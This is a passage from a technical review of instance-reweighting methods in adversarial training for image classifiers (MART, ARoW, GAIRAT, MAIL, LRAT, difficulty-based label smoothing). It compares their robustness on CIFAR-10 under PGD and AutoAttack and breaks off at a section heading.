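Zou and colleagues, who introduced MART (misclassification-aware adversarial training), began with an experiment on CIFAR-10. They trained an eight-layer convolutional network with PGD-AT until it classified 87% of the clean training images correctly. They put the misclassified 13% in one group and an equal number of correctly classified images in another. They then retrained the same network several times, each time treating one group differently, and measured test accuracy under twenty steps of PGD.

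| Change to one group | Effect if the group was misclassified | Effect if the group was classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Leave its images unperturbed | robust accuracy drops sharply | slight drop |
| Attack them with FGSM instead of PGD | hardly any change | robust accuracy tends to fall |
| Add a KL term to their loss | clear improvement | smaller improvement |

The misclassified images matter a lot, but the strength of the attack on them does not. This makes sense, because the network gets them wrong even without an attack.

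The sharp drop is weaker evidence for extra weight than it looks. Zou and colleagues fixed the groups before retraining, so a misclassified image stayed unperturbed even after the new network had learned to classify it. This permanently removed the hardest 13% of images from adversarial training, a much bigger change than lowering their weight while p is low. Max-margin adversarial training (MMA), an earlier method, leaves an image unperturbed only while the network misclassifies it. In the same paper's comparison on CIFAR-10, MMA had 48.33% accuracy under PGD, compared with 47.55% for PGD-AT. MMA also varies the perturbation budget from image to image, which may have offset some loss, but its result suggests that leaving misclassified images unperturbed temporarily need not reduce robustness.

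### The MART loss

MART starts from error counts. If the network misclassifies the clean image, MART counts one error when the perturbed prediction is wrong and another when it differs from the clean prediction. If the network classifies the clean image correctly, these two errors are the same event, so MART counts only the first. MART therefore multiplies the second error by an indicator that is 1 for images misclassified when clean and 0 for the rest.

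A hard switch has no useful gradient, so Zou and colleagues replace it with 1 − p. With β for the multiplier on the KL term, as in TRADES, the loss on one image is

$$-\ln q \;-\; \ln\Big(1-\max_{k\neq y} Q_k\Big) \;+\; \beta\,(1-p)\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q).$$

The first two terms make up the boosted cross-entropy, and the second penalises the most likely wrong class. If that class has probability m on the perturbed image, ordinary cross-entropy pushes its logit down by m, and the second term pushes it down by m again. With two classes, 1 − m equals q, so the boosted version is twice the ordinary cross-entropy. The attack maximises ordinary cross-entropy, as in PGD-AT, so it always works against the label, unlike the TRADES attack.

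The next table applies the loss to the three two-class cases from the section on gradients.

| Push on the perturbed labelled logit | p = 0.95, q = 0.60 | p = 0.50, q = 0.15 | p = 0.10, q = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL term in TRADES, before the multiplier β | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| KL term in MART, before the multiplier β | 0.018 | 0.175 | 0.072 |
| KL term in MART, β = 6 | 0.11 | 1.05 | 0.43 |
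| Boosted cross-entropy in MART | 0.80 | 1.70 | 1.96 |
| MART, total | 0.91 | 2.75 | 2.39 |

The factor 1 − p reduces the weight of the KL term by 95% for the confident image, by half for the image at 50% confidence and by a tenth for the least confident one. Since the factor never exceeds 1, it cannot add weight to any image. *A3T* (2022), which proposes the opposite, reducing the influence of misclassified images, likewise describes the factor as lowering the impact of correctly classified ones.

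For a given q, the KL push in MART is largest at p = (1 + q)/2, which is just above one half when the attack succeeds completely. The term therefore pushes hardest on images of middling confidence. The least confident image gets 82% of its total push from the boosted cross-entropy. PGD-AT already pushes that image about 2.5 times as hard as the confident one, and MART raises the ratio only to 2.6. The push on the image at even odds increases more, from 2.1 to 3.0 times the push on the confident image.

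MART also has no cross-entropy term for the clean image. In the third case, the KL term pulls the clean image's logit for the labelled class down by 0.82. Raising p reduces the loss by shrinking the factor 1 − p, but this pushes the logit up by only 0.05. The network therefore has to learn the label of such an image from its perturbed version.

### How much MART improves robustness

Zou and colleagues tested MART on a WRN-34-10 with two gradient-based attacks, PGD and CW (Carlini and Wagner). CW raises the highest wrong logit relative to the correct one instead of maximising cross-entropy. The table gives CIFAR-10 results. "Best" is the highest robust accuracy at any checkpoint, and "last" is the accuracy at the end of training.

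| Method | Clean (%) | PGD, best (%) | PGD, last (%) | CW, best (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 87.30 | 52.68 | 49.31 | 50.73 |
| TRADES | 84.22 | 56.40 | 53.16 | 51.98 |
| MART | 84.17 | 58.56 | 57.39 | 54.58 |

MART beats TRADES by 2.2 points under PGD at the best checkpoint and by 4.2 at the end of training, with the same clean accuracy. In another CIFAR-10 comparison, by Zou and colleagues, the gap under PGD was 5.3 points (55.57% for MART and 50.25% for TRADES). But the TRADES result and its clean accuracy of 82.90% are identical to those in the TRADES paper's own sweep at β = 4. Zou and colleagues probably copied them, in which case the two methods differed in training settings as well as loss.

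In an ablation of MART on a ResNet-18, removing the factor 1 − p lowered robust accuracy throughout training, and removing the KL term made overfitting worse after about epoch 80. Replacing the boosted cross-entropy with the ordinary one also lowered robust accuracy substantially, so part of MART's advantage does not come from how it weights the KL term. The effect of 1 − p is itself hard to isolate, because removing the factor raises the KL term's average weight and so changes the amount of regularisation as well as which images receive it.

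Zou and colleagues tested MART for gradient masking by checking that PGD beat FGSM, that white-box attacks beat black-box ones, and that a gradient-free attack did no better than PGD. MART passed, but Popovic and colleagues' counterexample means that passing these checks does not rule out masking.

MART compares less favourably under AutoAttack. *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* reports averages over five runs on CIFAR-10. On a ResNet-18, MART had 48.40% AutoAttack accuracy, TRADES 48.10% and PGD-AT 44.90%. On a WRN-32-10, MART had 51.40%, TRADES 53.40% and PGD-AT 48.46%. MART was clearly better than PGD-AT on both networks, but it only roughly tied with TRADES on the smaller one and was 2 points behind on the larger one. Its clean accuracy was also lower than that of TRADES, by 1.7 points on the smaller network and 1.6 on the larger one.

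MART also ranks above TRADES under PGD but below it under AutoAttack when both use extra unlabelled data. Carmon and colleagues' robust self-training applies the TRADES loss to 500,000 additional images. With the same images and a WRN-28-10, Zou and colleagues reported 65.04% for MART under PGD, 1.9 points above the 63.10% for robust self-training. The AutoAttack leaderboard figures in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* are 56.29% for MART and 59.53% for robust self-training, which puts MART 3.2 points behind. The MART network on the leaderboard may not be the one Zou and colleagues tested, because its clean accuracy is slightly different from the one they reported.

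### ARoW and the perturbed prediction

ARoW (anti-robust weighted regularisation) uses 1 − q as its weight instead of 1 − p. Yang, Kong and Kim derive ARoW from a new bound on robust error in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*. The new bound fixes a weakness in the one behind TRADES, which counts an attack that corrects a wrong answer the same as one that makes a right answer wrong.

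Let z(x) be an allowed perturbation of x that changes the predicted class, if one exists, and F(x) the class that the network predicts. The ARoW bound is

$$R_{\mathrm{rob}} \;\le\; R_{\mathrm{nat}} + \Pr\big[F(X)\neq F(z(X)) \text{ and } q<\tfrac12\big],$$

where q is the probability of the labelled class at z(X). Any image that counts towards boundary error also counts here, because its perturbed prediction is wrong and, ties aside, the labelled class therefore has a probability below one half. With two classes the reverse holds too. If the prediction changes and the labelled class ends up below one half, the clean prediction must have been correct. The bound is then exactly equal to the robust error.

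For training, ARoW replaces the condition q < 1/2 with 2(1 − q), which is at least 1 whenever the condition holds. With CE_LS for cross-entropy with label smoothing, the loss on one image is

$$\mathrm{CE}_{\mathrm{LS}}(P, y) \;+\; 2\beta\,(1-q)\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q).$$

Treating the weight 2(1 − q) as a constant gives KL pushes of 0.28, 0.60 and 0.16 in the three cases, before multiplying by β. The least confident image now gets 56% of the confident image's push, up from 23% in TRADES. It still gets the smallest push of the three, because p − q is small when p is small.

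The choice between p and q matters most when an attack corrects a wrong prediction. In the earlier example, where the attack raised the probability of the correct class from 0.10 to 0.70, the factor 1 − p would keep 90% of the misdirected KL penalty, while 1 − q would keep only 30%.

Yang and colleagues report that ARoW has higher clean and robust accuracy than MART and TRADES, and that its error rates differ less between classes than those of TRADES. The weight 1 − q may not account for all of the improvement, because label smoothing alone raised the AutoAttack accuracy of PGD-AT by 0.8 points in the matched experiments described in the previous section.

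### GAIRAT and the number of attack steps

GAIRAT (geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training) weights images by how quickly PGD breaks them. Let κ be the number of PGD steps after which the network first misclassifies the image, with κ = 0 if it misclassifies the clean image and κ = 10 if the image survives all ten steps. In its main experiments, *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* multiplies the cross-entropy on the perturbed image by

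$$w = \tfrac12\big[1+\tanh(5-\kappa)\big]$$

and then divides by the sum of the weights in the batch. Before this division, the weight is almost exactly 1 for an image that is already misclassified, 0.98 at κ = 3, 0.50 at κ = 5, 0.12 at κ = 6 and 0.00005 at κ = 10. An image that survives the attack therefore has practically no influence on the update. A low p is not necessary for a high weight: an image with p = 0.97 that PGD breaks in three steps gets nearly the same weight as one that the network already misclassifies. For the first part of training all images have equal weight, because κ means little until the network has learned something.

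One argument for such steep weights is that networks have limited capacity. Networks that easily fit all clean CIFAR-10 images were still far from fitting the perturbed ones after 100 epochs, so the paper proposes using that capacity on images near the decision boundary. The second argument is that cross-entropy no longer emphasizes these images by itself. In ordinary training, hard images have a large loss and therefore a large effect on the network's updates, but adversarial training teaches the network to prevent large losses, which makes the size of the loss a poorer guide to an image's importance.

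On a WRN-32-10, GAIRAT raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 51.96% to 57.81% at the best checkpoint and from 46.73% to 53.76% at the end of training. Clean accuracy fell by just over one percentage point. More extreme weights raised accuracy under PGD further but also reduced clean accuracy more.

GAIR-TRADES, the version for TRADES, applies the weights to the cross-entropy on the clean image and leaves the KL term unchanged. The stated reason is that the TRADES attack uses no label and so depends on the clean prediction for supervision. On a WRN-34-10, this raised clean accuracy from 84.88% to 86.99% and accuracy under twenty-step PGD from 56.43% to 63.32%. When the attack used five restarts of forty steps each, the gain in robust accuracy shrank from 6.9 points to 2.4, and even this attack was only a stronger version of the one used in training.

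A separate experiment replaced the 1 − p weight on the KL term of the MART loss with the GAIRAT weight, which made little difference to the result. Applying the same GAIRAT weights to the cross-entropy on the perturbed image improved MART's accuracy under PGD, which suggests that the exact weighting rule matters less for the KL term than for the cross-entropy. Both versions weighted the KL term, so the experiment doesn't show whether weighting it helps.

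### MAIL and probability margins

The step count in GAIRAT can take only eleven values, and it depends on the path that PGD happens to follow. MAIL (margin-aware instance reweighting learning) replaces it with the probability margin, which is the probability of the labelled class minus that of the most likely wrong class:

$$\mathrm{PM} = Q_y - \max_{k\neq y} Q_k.$$

The margin runs from −1 for a confident wrong answer to +1 for a confident right one. *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* computes it on either the clean or the perturbed image, and uses the perturbed one for its main results. The weight is

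$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{\gamma(\mathrm{PM}-b)}},$$

after which MAIL rescales the weights to average 1. The constant b sets the margin at which the weight is one half, and γ sets how steeply it falls from there.

Two versions of MAIL use very different settings. MAIL-AT weights the cross-entropy in PGD-AT, with γ = 10 and b = −0.5. MAIL-TRADES weights the KL term in TRADES, with γ = 2 and b = 0. These are their weights in the three cases, before rescaling:

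| Version | p = 0.95, q = 0.60 | p = 0.50, q = 0.15 | p = 0.10, q = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin on the perturbed image | 0.20 | −0.70 | −0.96 |
| MAIL-AT weight | 0.001 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| MAIL-TRADES weight | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

MAIL-AT nearly discards the first image, which survives the attack, much as GAIRAT would. MAIL-TRADES merely halves its weight relative to the other two.

### Results under AutoAttack

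The same paper tested these methods under PGD with 100 steps and under AutoAttack. The results are averages over five runs on CIFAR-10.

| Method | ResNet-18: clean (%) | PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) | WRN-32-10: clean (%) | PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 84.86 | 48.91 | 44.90 | 87.80 | 49.43 | 48.46 |
| GAIRAT | 83.22 | 54.81 | 33.35 | 86.30 | 58.74 | 40.30 |
| MAIL-AT | 84.52 | 55.25 | 44.22 | 84.83 | 58.86 | 47.10 |
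| TRADES | 84.00 | 52.66 | 48.10 | 86.36 | 54.88 | 53.40 |
| MAIL-TRADES | 81.84 | 53.68 | 50.60 | 84.00 | 57.40 | 53.90 |

Under PGD, GAIRAT scores 5.9 points higher than PGD-AT on the small network and 9.3 points higher on the large one, but under AutoAttack it scores 11.6 and 8.2 points lower. MAIL-AT also scores much higher than PGD-AT under PGD, but only slightly lower under AutoAttack.

MAIL-TRADES is the only reweighted method in the table that improves on its unweighted counterpart under AutoAttack. On the ResNet-18, it gains 2.5 points of robust accuracy and loses 2.2 points of clean accuracy, a better ratio than in the earlier matched comparison of TRADES with PGD-AT. On the WRN-32-10, it gains only 0.5 points and loses 2.4. Raising β also increases robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy, so only a sweep of β could separate its effect from that of the reweighting. Adding the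 margin weights to MART, which already has its own weights, lowered its AutoAttack accuracy on the ResNet-18 from 48.40% to 47.20%.

The baselines may also be too weak. The plain PGD-AT ResNet-18 in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* scored 3.9 points higher under AutoAttack than the one in the table, slightly above MART. MAIL-TRADES still beats that paper's TRADES by 1.5 points on ResNet-18, but by only 0.1 on wide networks. These comparisons are rough because they cross papers and, for the wide networks, slightly different architectures. They do show that much of the apparent benefit of reweighting is no larger than the effect of ordinary training settings.

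### Why GAIRAT fails against other attacks

*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* acknowledges that GAIRAT withstands some attacks better than others. It reports that CW reduced the robust accuracy of both GAIRAT and PGD-AT to around 40%, and attributes this to the difference between the attacks used in training and testing. Later evaluations found no such drop for PGD-AT. In the MAIL experiments on a ResNet-18, for example, PGD-AT had 51.61% accuracy under CW and GAIRAT had 39.86%.

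Gao, Liu and colleagues argue in *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (2021) that an image can be safe from one attack and vulnerable to another. They found that the 20% of CIFAR-10 training images most vulnerable to PGD differed considerably from the 20% most vulnerable to CW. GAIRAT gave about four fifths of the training images a weight below 0.2. If some of these images are safe only from PGD, the network learns little from them and another attack can still succeed.

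One of Gao and colleagues' own experiments suggests that this explanation is incomplete. When they trained GAIRAT with CW instead of PGD, its accuracy under CW fell in the same way. They conclude that the weighting formula works only with PGD, but if the drop came simply from a mismatch between the training and test attacks, training with CW would have removed it.

Gradient masking is another possible cause, and *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* considers it the probable one. On the ResNet-18, robust accuracy is lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, by 4.0 points for PGD-AT and 21.5 for GAIRAT. CW also uses gradients and is a much more effective attack than PGD against GAIRAT, so the network's gradients cannot all be useless. The problem seems to be the gradient of cross-entropy, the loss that GAIRAT reweights and PGD maximises.

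The low robust accuracy of GAIR-TRADES is also hard to explain by saying that the network simply neglects some perturbed images, because the method reweights only the clean cross-entropy and keeps full weight on every image in the KL term. In Gao and colleagues' tests at epoch 60, its AutoAttack accuracy was 35.29% on a ResNet-18, compared with 48.15% for TRADES, and 37.82% on a WRN-32-10, compared with 52.14% for TRADES.

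### LRAT and training on several attacks

LRAT (locally reweighted adversarial training) is Gao and colleagues' remedy. It attacks each image with both PGD and CW and gives each perturbed copy its own weight. With ω₁ and ω₂ for the two weights and q₁ and q₂ for the probabilities of the labelled class on the two copies, the loss on one image is

$$-\omega_1\ln q_1 - \omega_2\ln q_2 - \max(C-\omega_1-\omega_2,\,0)\,\ln p.$$

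The last term keeps an image from dropping out of training when both weights are small. It gives the clean image enough weight to bring the total up to C, which is 0.1 in the experiments. Gao and colleagues also tried a version that gives this extra weight to the PGD copy.

The weight is 2√(1 − q₁) for the PGD copy, and the CW copy uses the same formula with the probability margin in place of q₁. This gives some images more total weight than others, although Gao and colleagues describe the method as reweighting within each image and not between images. A PGD copy with q₁ = 0.02 has a weight of 1.98, which is 4.4 times the weight of 0.45 for a copy with q₁ = 0.95. In GAIRAT, an image that is already misclassified has over 20,000 times the weight of one that stays correctly classified through ten attack steps. LRAT's gentler weights could therefore account for as much of its difference from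 GAIRAT as its second attack does.

The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a data set of photographed house numbers.

| Data set | Method | Clean (%) | PGD (%) | CW (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD-AT | 82.88 | 51.16 | 49.74 | 48.57 |
| CIFAR-10 | GAIRAT | 80.97 | 56.29 | 45.77 | 32.57 |
| CIFAR-10 | LRAT | 82.80 | 53.01 | 50.49 | 48.60 |
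| SVHN | PGD-AT | 92.38 | 55.97 | 52.90 | 47.84 |
| SVHN | GAIRAT | 90.31 | 62.96 | 47.17 | 38.74 |
| SVHN | LRAT | 92.30 | 59.76 | 55.47 | 47.65 |

LRAT improves on PGD-AT by 0.8 to 3.8 points under both attacks that it trains on. Under AutoAttack, the difference is at most 0.2 points in either direction. The same is true on a WRN-32-10, where LRAT scores 46.13% and PGD-AT scores 46.21%. (For GAIRAT on that network, the paper lists 44.63% under both CW and AutoAttack, probably by mistake.) The TRADES version of LRAT is also within 0.1 points of plain TRADES under AutoAttack on both networks. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement under AutoAttack is minor. They explain this the same way as GAIRAT's failure, saying that AutoAttack contains attacks that LRAT has not trained on.

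Their ablation on CIFAR-10 shows that the weights contribute little. Reweighted training reached 47.72% under AutoAttack with PGD alone, 47.81% with CW alone and 47.80% with both, all below unweighted PGD-AT. Adding the minimum weight raised the result to 48.60% when applied to the clean image and 48.90% when applied to the PGD copy. The best version beats PGD-AT by 0.3 points but requires two attacks on every image.

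*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* contains a similar combination for unlabelled data. It starts from robust self-training and splits the KL term between a PGD copy of each image, with weight w, and a CW copy, with weight 1 − w. The weights sum to 1, so every image gets the same total KL weight and only the mix of attacks changes. With a WRN-28-10, the method reached 89.36% clean and 59.64% AutoAttack accuracy, both within 0.4 points of the original robust self-training, which used neither weights nor CW.

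## Does it help to give hard examples less weight?

In one CIFAR-10 experiment, removing the hardest images from training, which amounts to giving them zero weight, made the network more robust. Lee and colleagues ranked the 50,000 training images by how often the network misclassified them during training, then dropped 10,000 from one end of the ranking. They trained a WRN-28-10 with PGD-AT and measured robust accuracy with adaptive auto attack (A³), which, like AutoAttack, is a stricter test than plain PGD.

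| Images removed | Clean (%) | A³ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19 | 51.80 |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.27 | 49.71 |
| 10,000 hardest | 84.70 | 53.36 |

Removing the hardest fifth of the training images raised robust accuracy by 1.6 points but lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points. Removing the easiest fifth reduced robust accuracy, as losing that much data normally would. Removing only the hardest 5,000 images gave a better trade-off, raising robust accuracy by 0.8 points and lowering clean accuracy by the same amount. Removing more than 20% of the data made robust accuracy fall again. With a perturbation budget of 2/255 instead of 8/255, removing the hardest 10% lowered both accuracies, so the benefit depends on a fairly strong attack.

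Pruning also changes the mix of classes, because the hard images are mostly birds, cats, deer, dogs and frogs. With TRADES, removing the hardest 10% of all images raised A³ accuracy from 54.08% to 54.64%, but removing the hardest 10% of each class raised it only to 54.22%. Under three other measures of difficulty, per-class pruning left robust accuracy slightly below the baseline. Much of the small gain from pruning TRADES may come from training on fewer images of the difficult classes.

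Lee and colleagues also trained networks on only 10,000 images, either the easiest or the hardest. For each adversarial result, the table lists clean accuracy and then robust accuracy.

| Training images | Ordinary training, clean (%) | Budget 2/255 (%) | Budget 4/255 (%) | Budget 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 easiest | 78.46 | 75.66 / 62.00 | 69.65 / 51.51 | 61.63 / 39.56 |
| 10,000 hardest | 77.60 | 45.47 / 22.54 | 32.17 / 9.04 | 19.92 / 8.68 |

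In ordinary training, the hard images were almost as useful as the easy ones. Training on them with PGD-AT at the usual budget produced a network with 8.68% robust accuracy, below the 10% it would get by always predicting the same class. The uneven class mix cannot fully explain this result, since ordinary training worked with the same images.

### A model of memorisation

Lee and colleagues explain these results with a model that adds a memorisation feature to the strong and weak features of Tsipras and colleagues. The memorisation feature stands for whatever lets a network recognise one particular training image. Labels are −1 or +1, and every feature that carries a signal also carries random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

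| Feature | Normal image | Hard image in training | Hard image in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | mean ηy | 0 | 0 |
| Many weak ones | mean βηy | mean βηy | mean βηy |
| Memorisation | 0 | mean ηy | mean βηy |

Here β lies between 0 and 1, and the attack budget ε lies between βη and η. An attack can therefore flip the sign of a weak feature's mean but not a strong feature's. For example, with η = 2, β = 0.25 and ε = 1, an attack can shift the weak feature's mean from 0.5 to −0.5 but can only reduce the strong feature's from 2 to 1.

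Adversarial training on m normal and n hard images gives the weak features no weight. The strong feature and the memorisation feature get weights of

$$w_{\mathrm{strong}} = \frac{m}{\sqrt{m^2+n^2}}, \qquad w_{\mathrm{mem}} = \frac{n}{\sqrt{m^2+n^2}}.$$

For 40,000 normal and 10,000 hard images, the weights are 0.97 and 0.24. The memorisation feature gets weight because it looks robust in training, but an attack can reverse it on new images. Lee and colleagues prove that adding hard images lowers robust accuracy on both normal and hard test images. Adding them also lowers clean accuracy on normal images but raises it on hard ones. The approximate condition for overall clean accuracy to rise is n³ ≤ βm³, which in this example requires only that β be at least 0.016. The model therefore matches experiments in which pruning hard images improves robust accuracy and reduces clean accuracy.

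The theorems rest on the assumption that a hard image contains no robust feature at all, and that its memorisation feature is robust in training and fragile afterwards. This comes close to assuming the conclusion. The proof also needs a constant bias b, which the classifier adds to its score and which stays fixed as hard images are added. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, clean accuracy on normal images is

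$$\tfrac12\left[\Phi(\eta+g)+\Phi(\eta-g)\right], \qquad g = \frac{b\sqrt{m^2+n^2}}{m},$$

and replacing η with η − ε gives the robust accuracy. If b = 0, then g = 0 and the number of hard images makes no difference. With b = 0.5 and the values above, adding 10,000 hard images to 40,000 normal ones lowers robust accuracy only from 81.2% to 81.1%. The model can explain the direction of the effect but not its size.

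Two experiments test the assumption more directly. In one, Lee and colleagues trained networks with and without the 5,000 hardest images and then attacked those images. The network trained with them reached up to 100% robust accuracy on them, while the network trained without them scored 0%. Networks still had substantial robust accuracy on easy images they had not trained on. The ranking had selected images that networks tend to get wrong, which partly explains the 0%.

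The other experiment gave the 5,000 hardest images random labels. At the end of PGD-AT training, clean accuracy was 82.31%, compared with 86.82% for the true labels, but robust accuracy hardly changed (45.67% with random labels and 46.07% with true ones). Training without these images gave 85.99% clean and 48.81% robust accuracy. TRADES showed the same pattern. The true labels of these images therefore helped the network to classify clean images but contributed almost nothing to its robustness. The random-label result is the better evidence for the memorisation account, because the selection of the images cannot explain it.

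### Fitting random labels

A network can only learn a random label by memorising it. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* used this to compare the two losses by training a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with every training label replaced by a random one. TRADES reached nearly 100% accuracy on the training images, both clean and perturbed. PGD-AT did not converge, and changing the architecture, the optimiser, the number of attack steps or the perturbation budget did not help. With true labels, both methods fit almost the whole training set.

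TRADES learned the random labels in two stages. For about the first 25 epochs, accuracy rose only on the clean training images, and the network learned the perturbed ones later. This matches the gradient formulas, in which the KL term can have a large gradient on a perturbed image only after the clean term has raised p. The result also shows that a small initial gradient does not prevent a network from memorising an image. Data augmentation, weight decay and dropout didn't stop TRADES from memorising the labels either.

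The different outcomes seem to depend on how steady the gradients are. Let L be the cross-entropy on a clean image and J the largest cross-entropy within the budget, as in PGD-AT. Suppose that moving the image by a distance d changes the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the weights by at most Kd. For any two sets of weights θ₁ and θ₂,

$$\|\nabla J(\theta_1)-\nabla J(\theta_2)\| \le \|\nabla L(\theta_1)-\nabla L(\theta_2)\| + 2\epsilon K.$$

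The bound follows in three steps:

1. At θ₁, the perturbed image is at most ε from the clean one, so the gradients of J and L differ by at most εK.
2. Moving from θ₁ to θ₂ changes the gradient of L by the first term on the right.
3. At θ₂, the gradients of L and J again differ by at most εK.

When the two sets of weights are nearly equal, the first term is close to zero but 2εK is not. A small weight update can lead the attack to a different perturbation, which may make the gradient jump. The theorem allows such jumps but doesn't prove that they happen, so the study also measured them. It moved the weights of an untrained network slightly in a random direction and found that the gradient of PGD-AT changed abruptly, while the gradients of TRADES and clean cross-entropy changed more smoothly. During training, the gradients for the same data were also less similar from one epoch to the next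 under PGD-AT.

TRADES is steadier early on because the clean cross-entropy that dominates its gradient in the first epochs involves no attack. The study confirmed the importance of the clean term by adding it to PGD-AT:

$$(1-\gamma)\,L + \gamma J.$$

It raised γ gradually from 0 to 1, so training began with ordinary cross-entropy and ended with plain PGD-AT. With this schedule, the network learned the random labels. This is stronger evidence than the gradient measurements alone, because changing the suspected cause removed the failure.

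### One-hot labels and robust overfitting

*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* attributes robust overfitting to the memorisation of one-hot labels. It argues that some images lie near a decision boundary, so full confidence in their worst perturbed versions is unjustified even if their labels are correct. Once the learning rate falls, the network starts to fit these images anyway, and test robustness declines.

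In support of this, the study found that robust overfitting did not occur with small perturbation budgets, where one-hot labels are more reasonable. It also found that the images with a high adversarial loss were largely the same in two networks trained from different random seeds. Kendall's rank coefficient between the two rankings was 0.85, which means that, ties aside, both networks ranked about 92% of image pairs in the same order of difficulty. Difficulty therefore depends mostly on the images rather than on chance differences between training runs.

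Lee and colleagues found that robust accuracy on the 10,000 hardest training images began to rise when the learning rate fell at epoch 100, just as test robust accuracy began to drop. Accuracy on the easiest images stayed the same. They also trained on 10,000 hard and 10,000 random images until the learning rate fell, then continued in separate runs with all of them, only the hard ones or only the random ones. Test robust accuracy rose only in the run without the hard images.

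*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* uses temporal ensembling as a remedy. This method keeps a running average of the network's predictions on each clean image and penalises the squared distance between that average and the prediction on the perturbed image. If the network has never been confident about an image, the penalty discourages it from suddenly fitting the one-hot label. The study compared this method with uniform label smoothing and with co-teaching, in which two networks each select training images for the other and leave out those whose labels look unreliable. The results are for PGD-AT with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

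| Method | Clean, best (%) | PGD, best (%) | AutoAttack, best (%) | AutoAttack, final (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 83.75 | 52.64 | 47.74 | 41.84 |
| Label smoothing | 82.68 | 53.70 | 49.02 | 44.39 |
| Co-teaching | 81.94 | 51.27 | 49.60 | 48.49 |
| Temporal ensembling | 82.35 | 55.79 | 50.59 | 49.62 |

Temporal ensembling reduced the late fall in AutoAttack accuracy from 5.9 points to 1.0, while label smoothing reduced it only to 4.6. Temporal ensembling also raised accuracy at the "best" checkpoint, the one with the highest test accuracy under PGD. Its results support the link between one-hot labels and the late fall, although its penalty constrains the network on every image and could help for other reasons.

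The study describes co-teaching as inferior because it discards training data. But co-teaching raised AutoAttack accuracy over plain PGD-AT by 1.9 points at the best checkpoint and 6.7 at the end of training, although it lowered accuracy under PGD at the best checkpoint. This agrees with the pruning results of Lee and colleagues, who used a different selection rule and network.

### Softer labels for harder images

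Lee and colleagues propose difficulty proportional label smoothing (DPLS), which keeps all the images but asks for less confidence on the hard ones:

1. Train for 90 epochs and count how often the network misclassifies each clean image.
2. Rescale the counts to a difficulty score s, from 0 for the easiest image to 1 for the hardest.
3. For the rest of training, set the target probability of the labelled class to t = 1 − (1 − λ)s and divide the remainder equally among the other classes.

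With λ = 0.5 and ten classes, the hardest image has a target of 0.5 for the labelled class and 0.056 for each other class. An image with s = 0.5 has a target of 0.75 for the labelled class, and the easiest image keeps its one-hot label.

In PGD-AT, lowering the label's target probability from 1 to t changes the push on the perturbed labelled logit from 1 − q to t − q. With t = 0.5 and q = 0.02, the push on the hardest image falls from 0.98 to 0.48. It reaches zero at q = 0.5 and then reverses. If the network has already memorised the image and q is 0.95, training pushes the logit down with a strength of 0.45. Multiplying the ordinary loss by 0.5 would also halve the push at the start, but it would keep pushing the logit up until q reached 1.

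Lee and colleagues tested this difference by comparing DPLS with down-weighting, which uses the same difficulty scores to reduce the weight of hard images in the loss. The TRADES versions of both methods apply these weights to the KL term, but only DPLS softens the labels in the clean cross-entropy. The table gives results for CIFAR-10. Pruning removes the hardest 10% of images, and uniform smoothing has about the same average target as DPLS.

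| Method | PGD-AT: clean (%) | PGD (%) | A³ (%) | TRADES: clean (%) | PGD (%) | A³ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 87.19 | 56.44 | 51.80 | 85.66 | 58.46 | 54.08 |
| Pruning | 86.44 | 56.18 | 52.56 | 84.07 | 58.04 | 54.64 |
| Down-weighting | 86.10 | 57.32 | 53.20 | 84.63 | 58.54 | 54.88 |
| Uniform smoothing | 86.96 | 57.20 | 51.99 | 86.32 | 58.72 | 54.02 |
| DPLS | 87.13 | 58.43 | 54.03 | 85.36 | 59.33 | 55.19 |

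Giving hard examples less weight raised robust accuracy by 1.4 points for PGD-AT and 0.8 for TRADES, but lowered clean accuracy by about one point in each case. DPLS raised robust accuracy more, by 2.2 and 1.1 points, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Lee and colleagues don't report how much results varied between runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

On CIFAR-10, the gain from DPLS doesn't appear to come from gradient masking, because DPLS also raised the accuracy of PGD-AT from 61.13% to 62.14% under RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted labels. Accuracy under PGD was misleading on SVHN, where DPLS raised it from 52.88% to 76.53% for PGD-AT but raised accuracy under A³ only from 35.20% to 42.01%. On CIFAR-100, DPLS also improved accuracy under A³, by 2.0 points for PGD-AT and 1.6 for TRADES.

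With DPLS, PGD-AT's robust accuracy on the five hardest CIFAR-10 classes rose from 35.98% to 39.44%, a larger gain than on the five easiest, so the method does not just sacrifice the difficult classes. The difficulty scores don't need to be very precise. Counting errors for only ten epochs still gave PGD-AT about two thirds of the full gain under A³, with an accuracy of 53.34%.

The experiments support DPLS's use of smoothing proportional to difficulty better than the theorem does. The proof minimises a linear function of the targets, each restricted to between 0.5 and 1. A linear function reaches its minimum at the ends of such ranges, so without another constraint each image would get either a full label or the maximum smoothing, rather than smoothing in proportion to its difficulty.

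### Stopping the attack early

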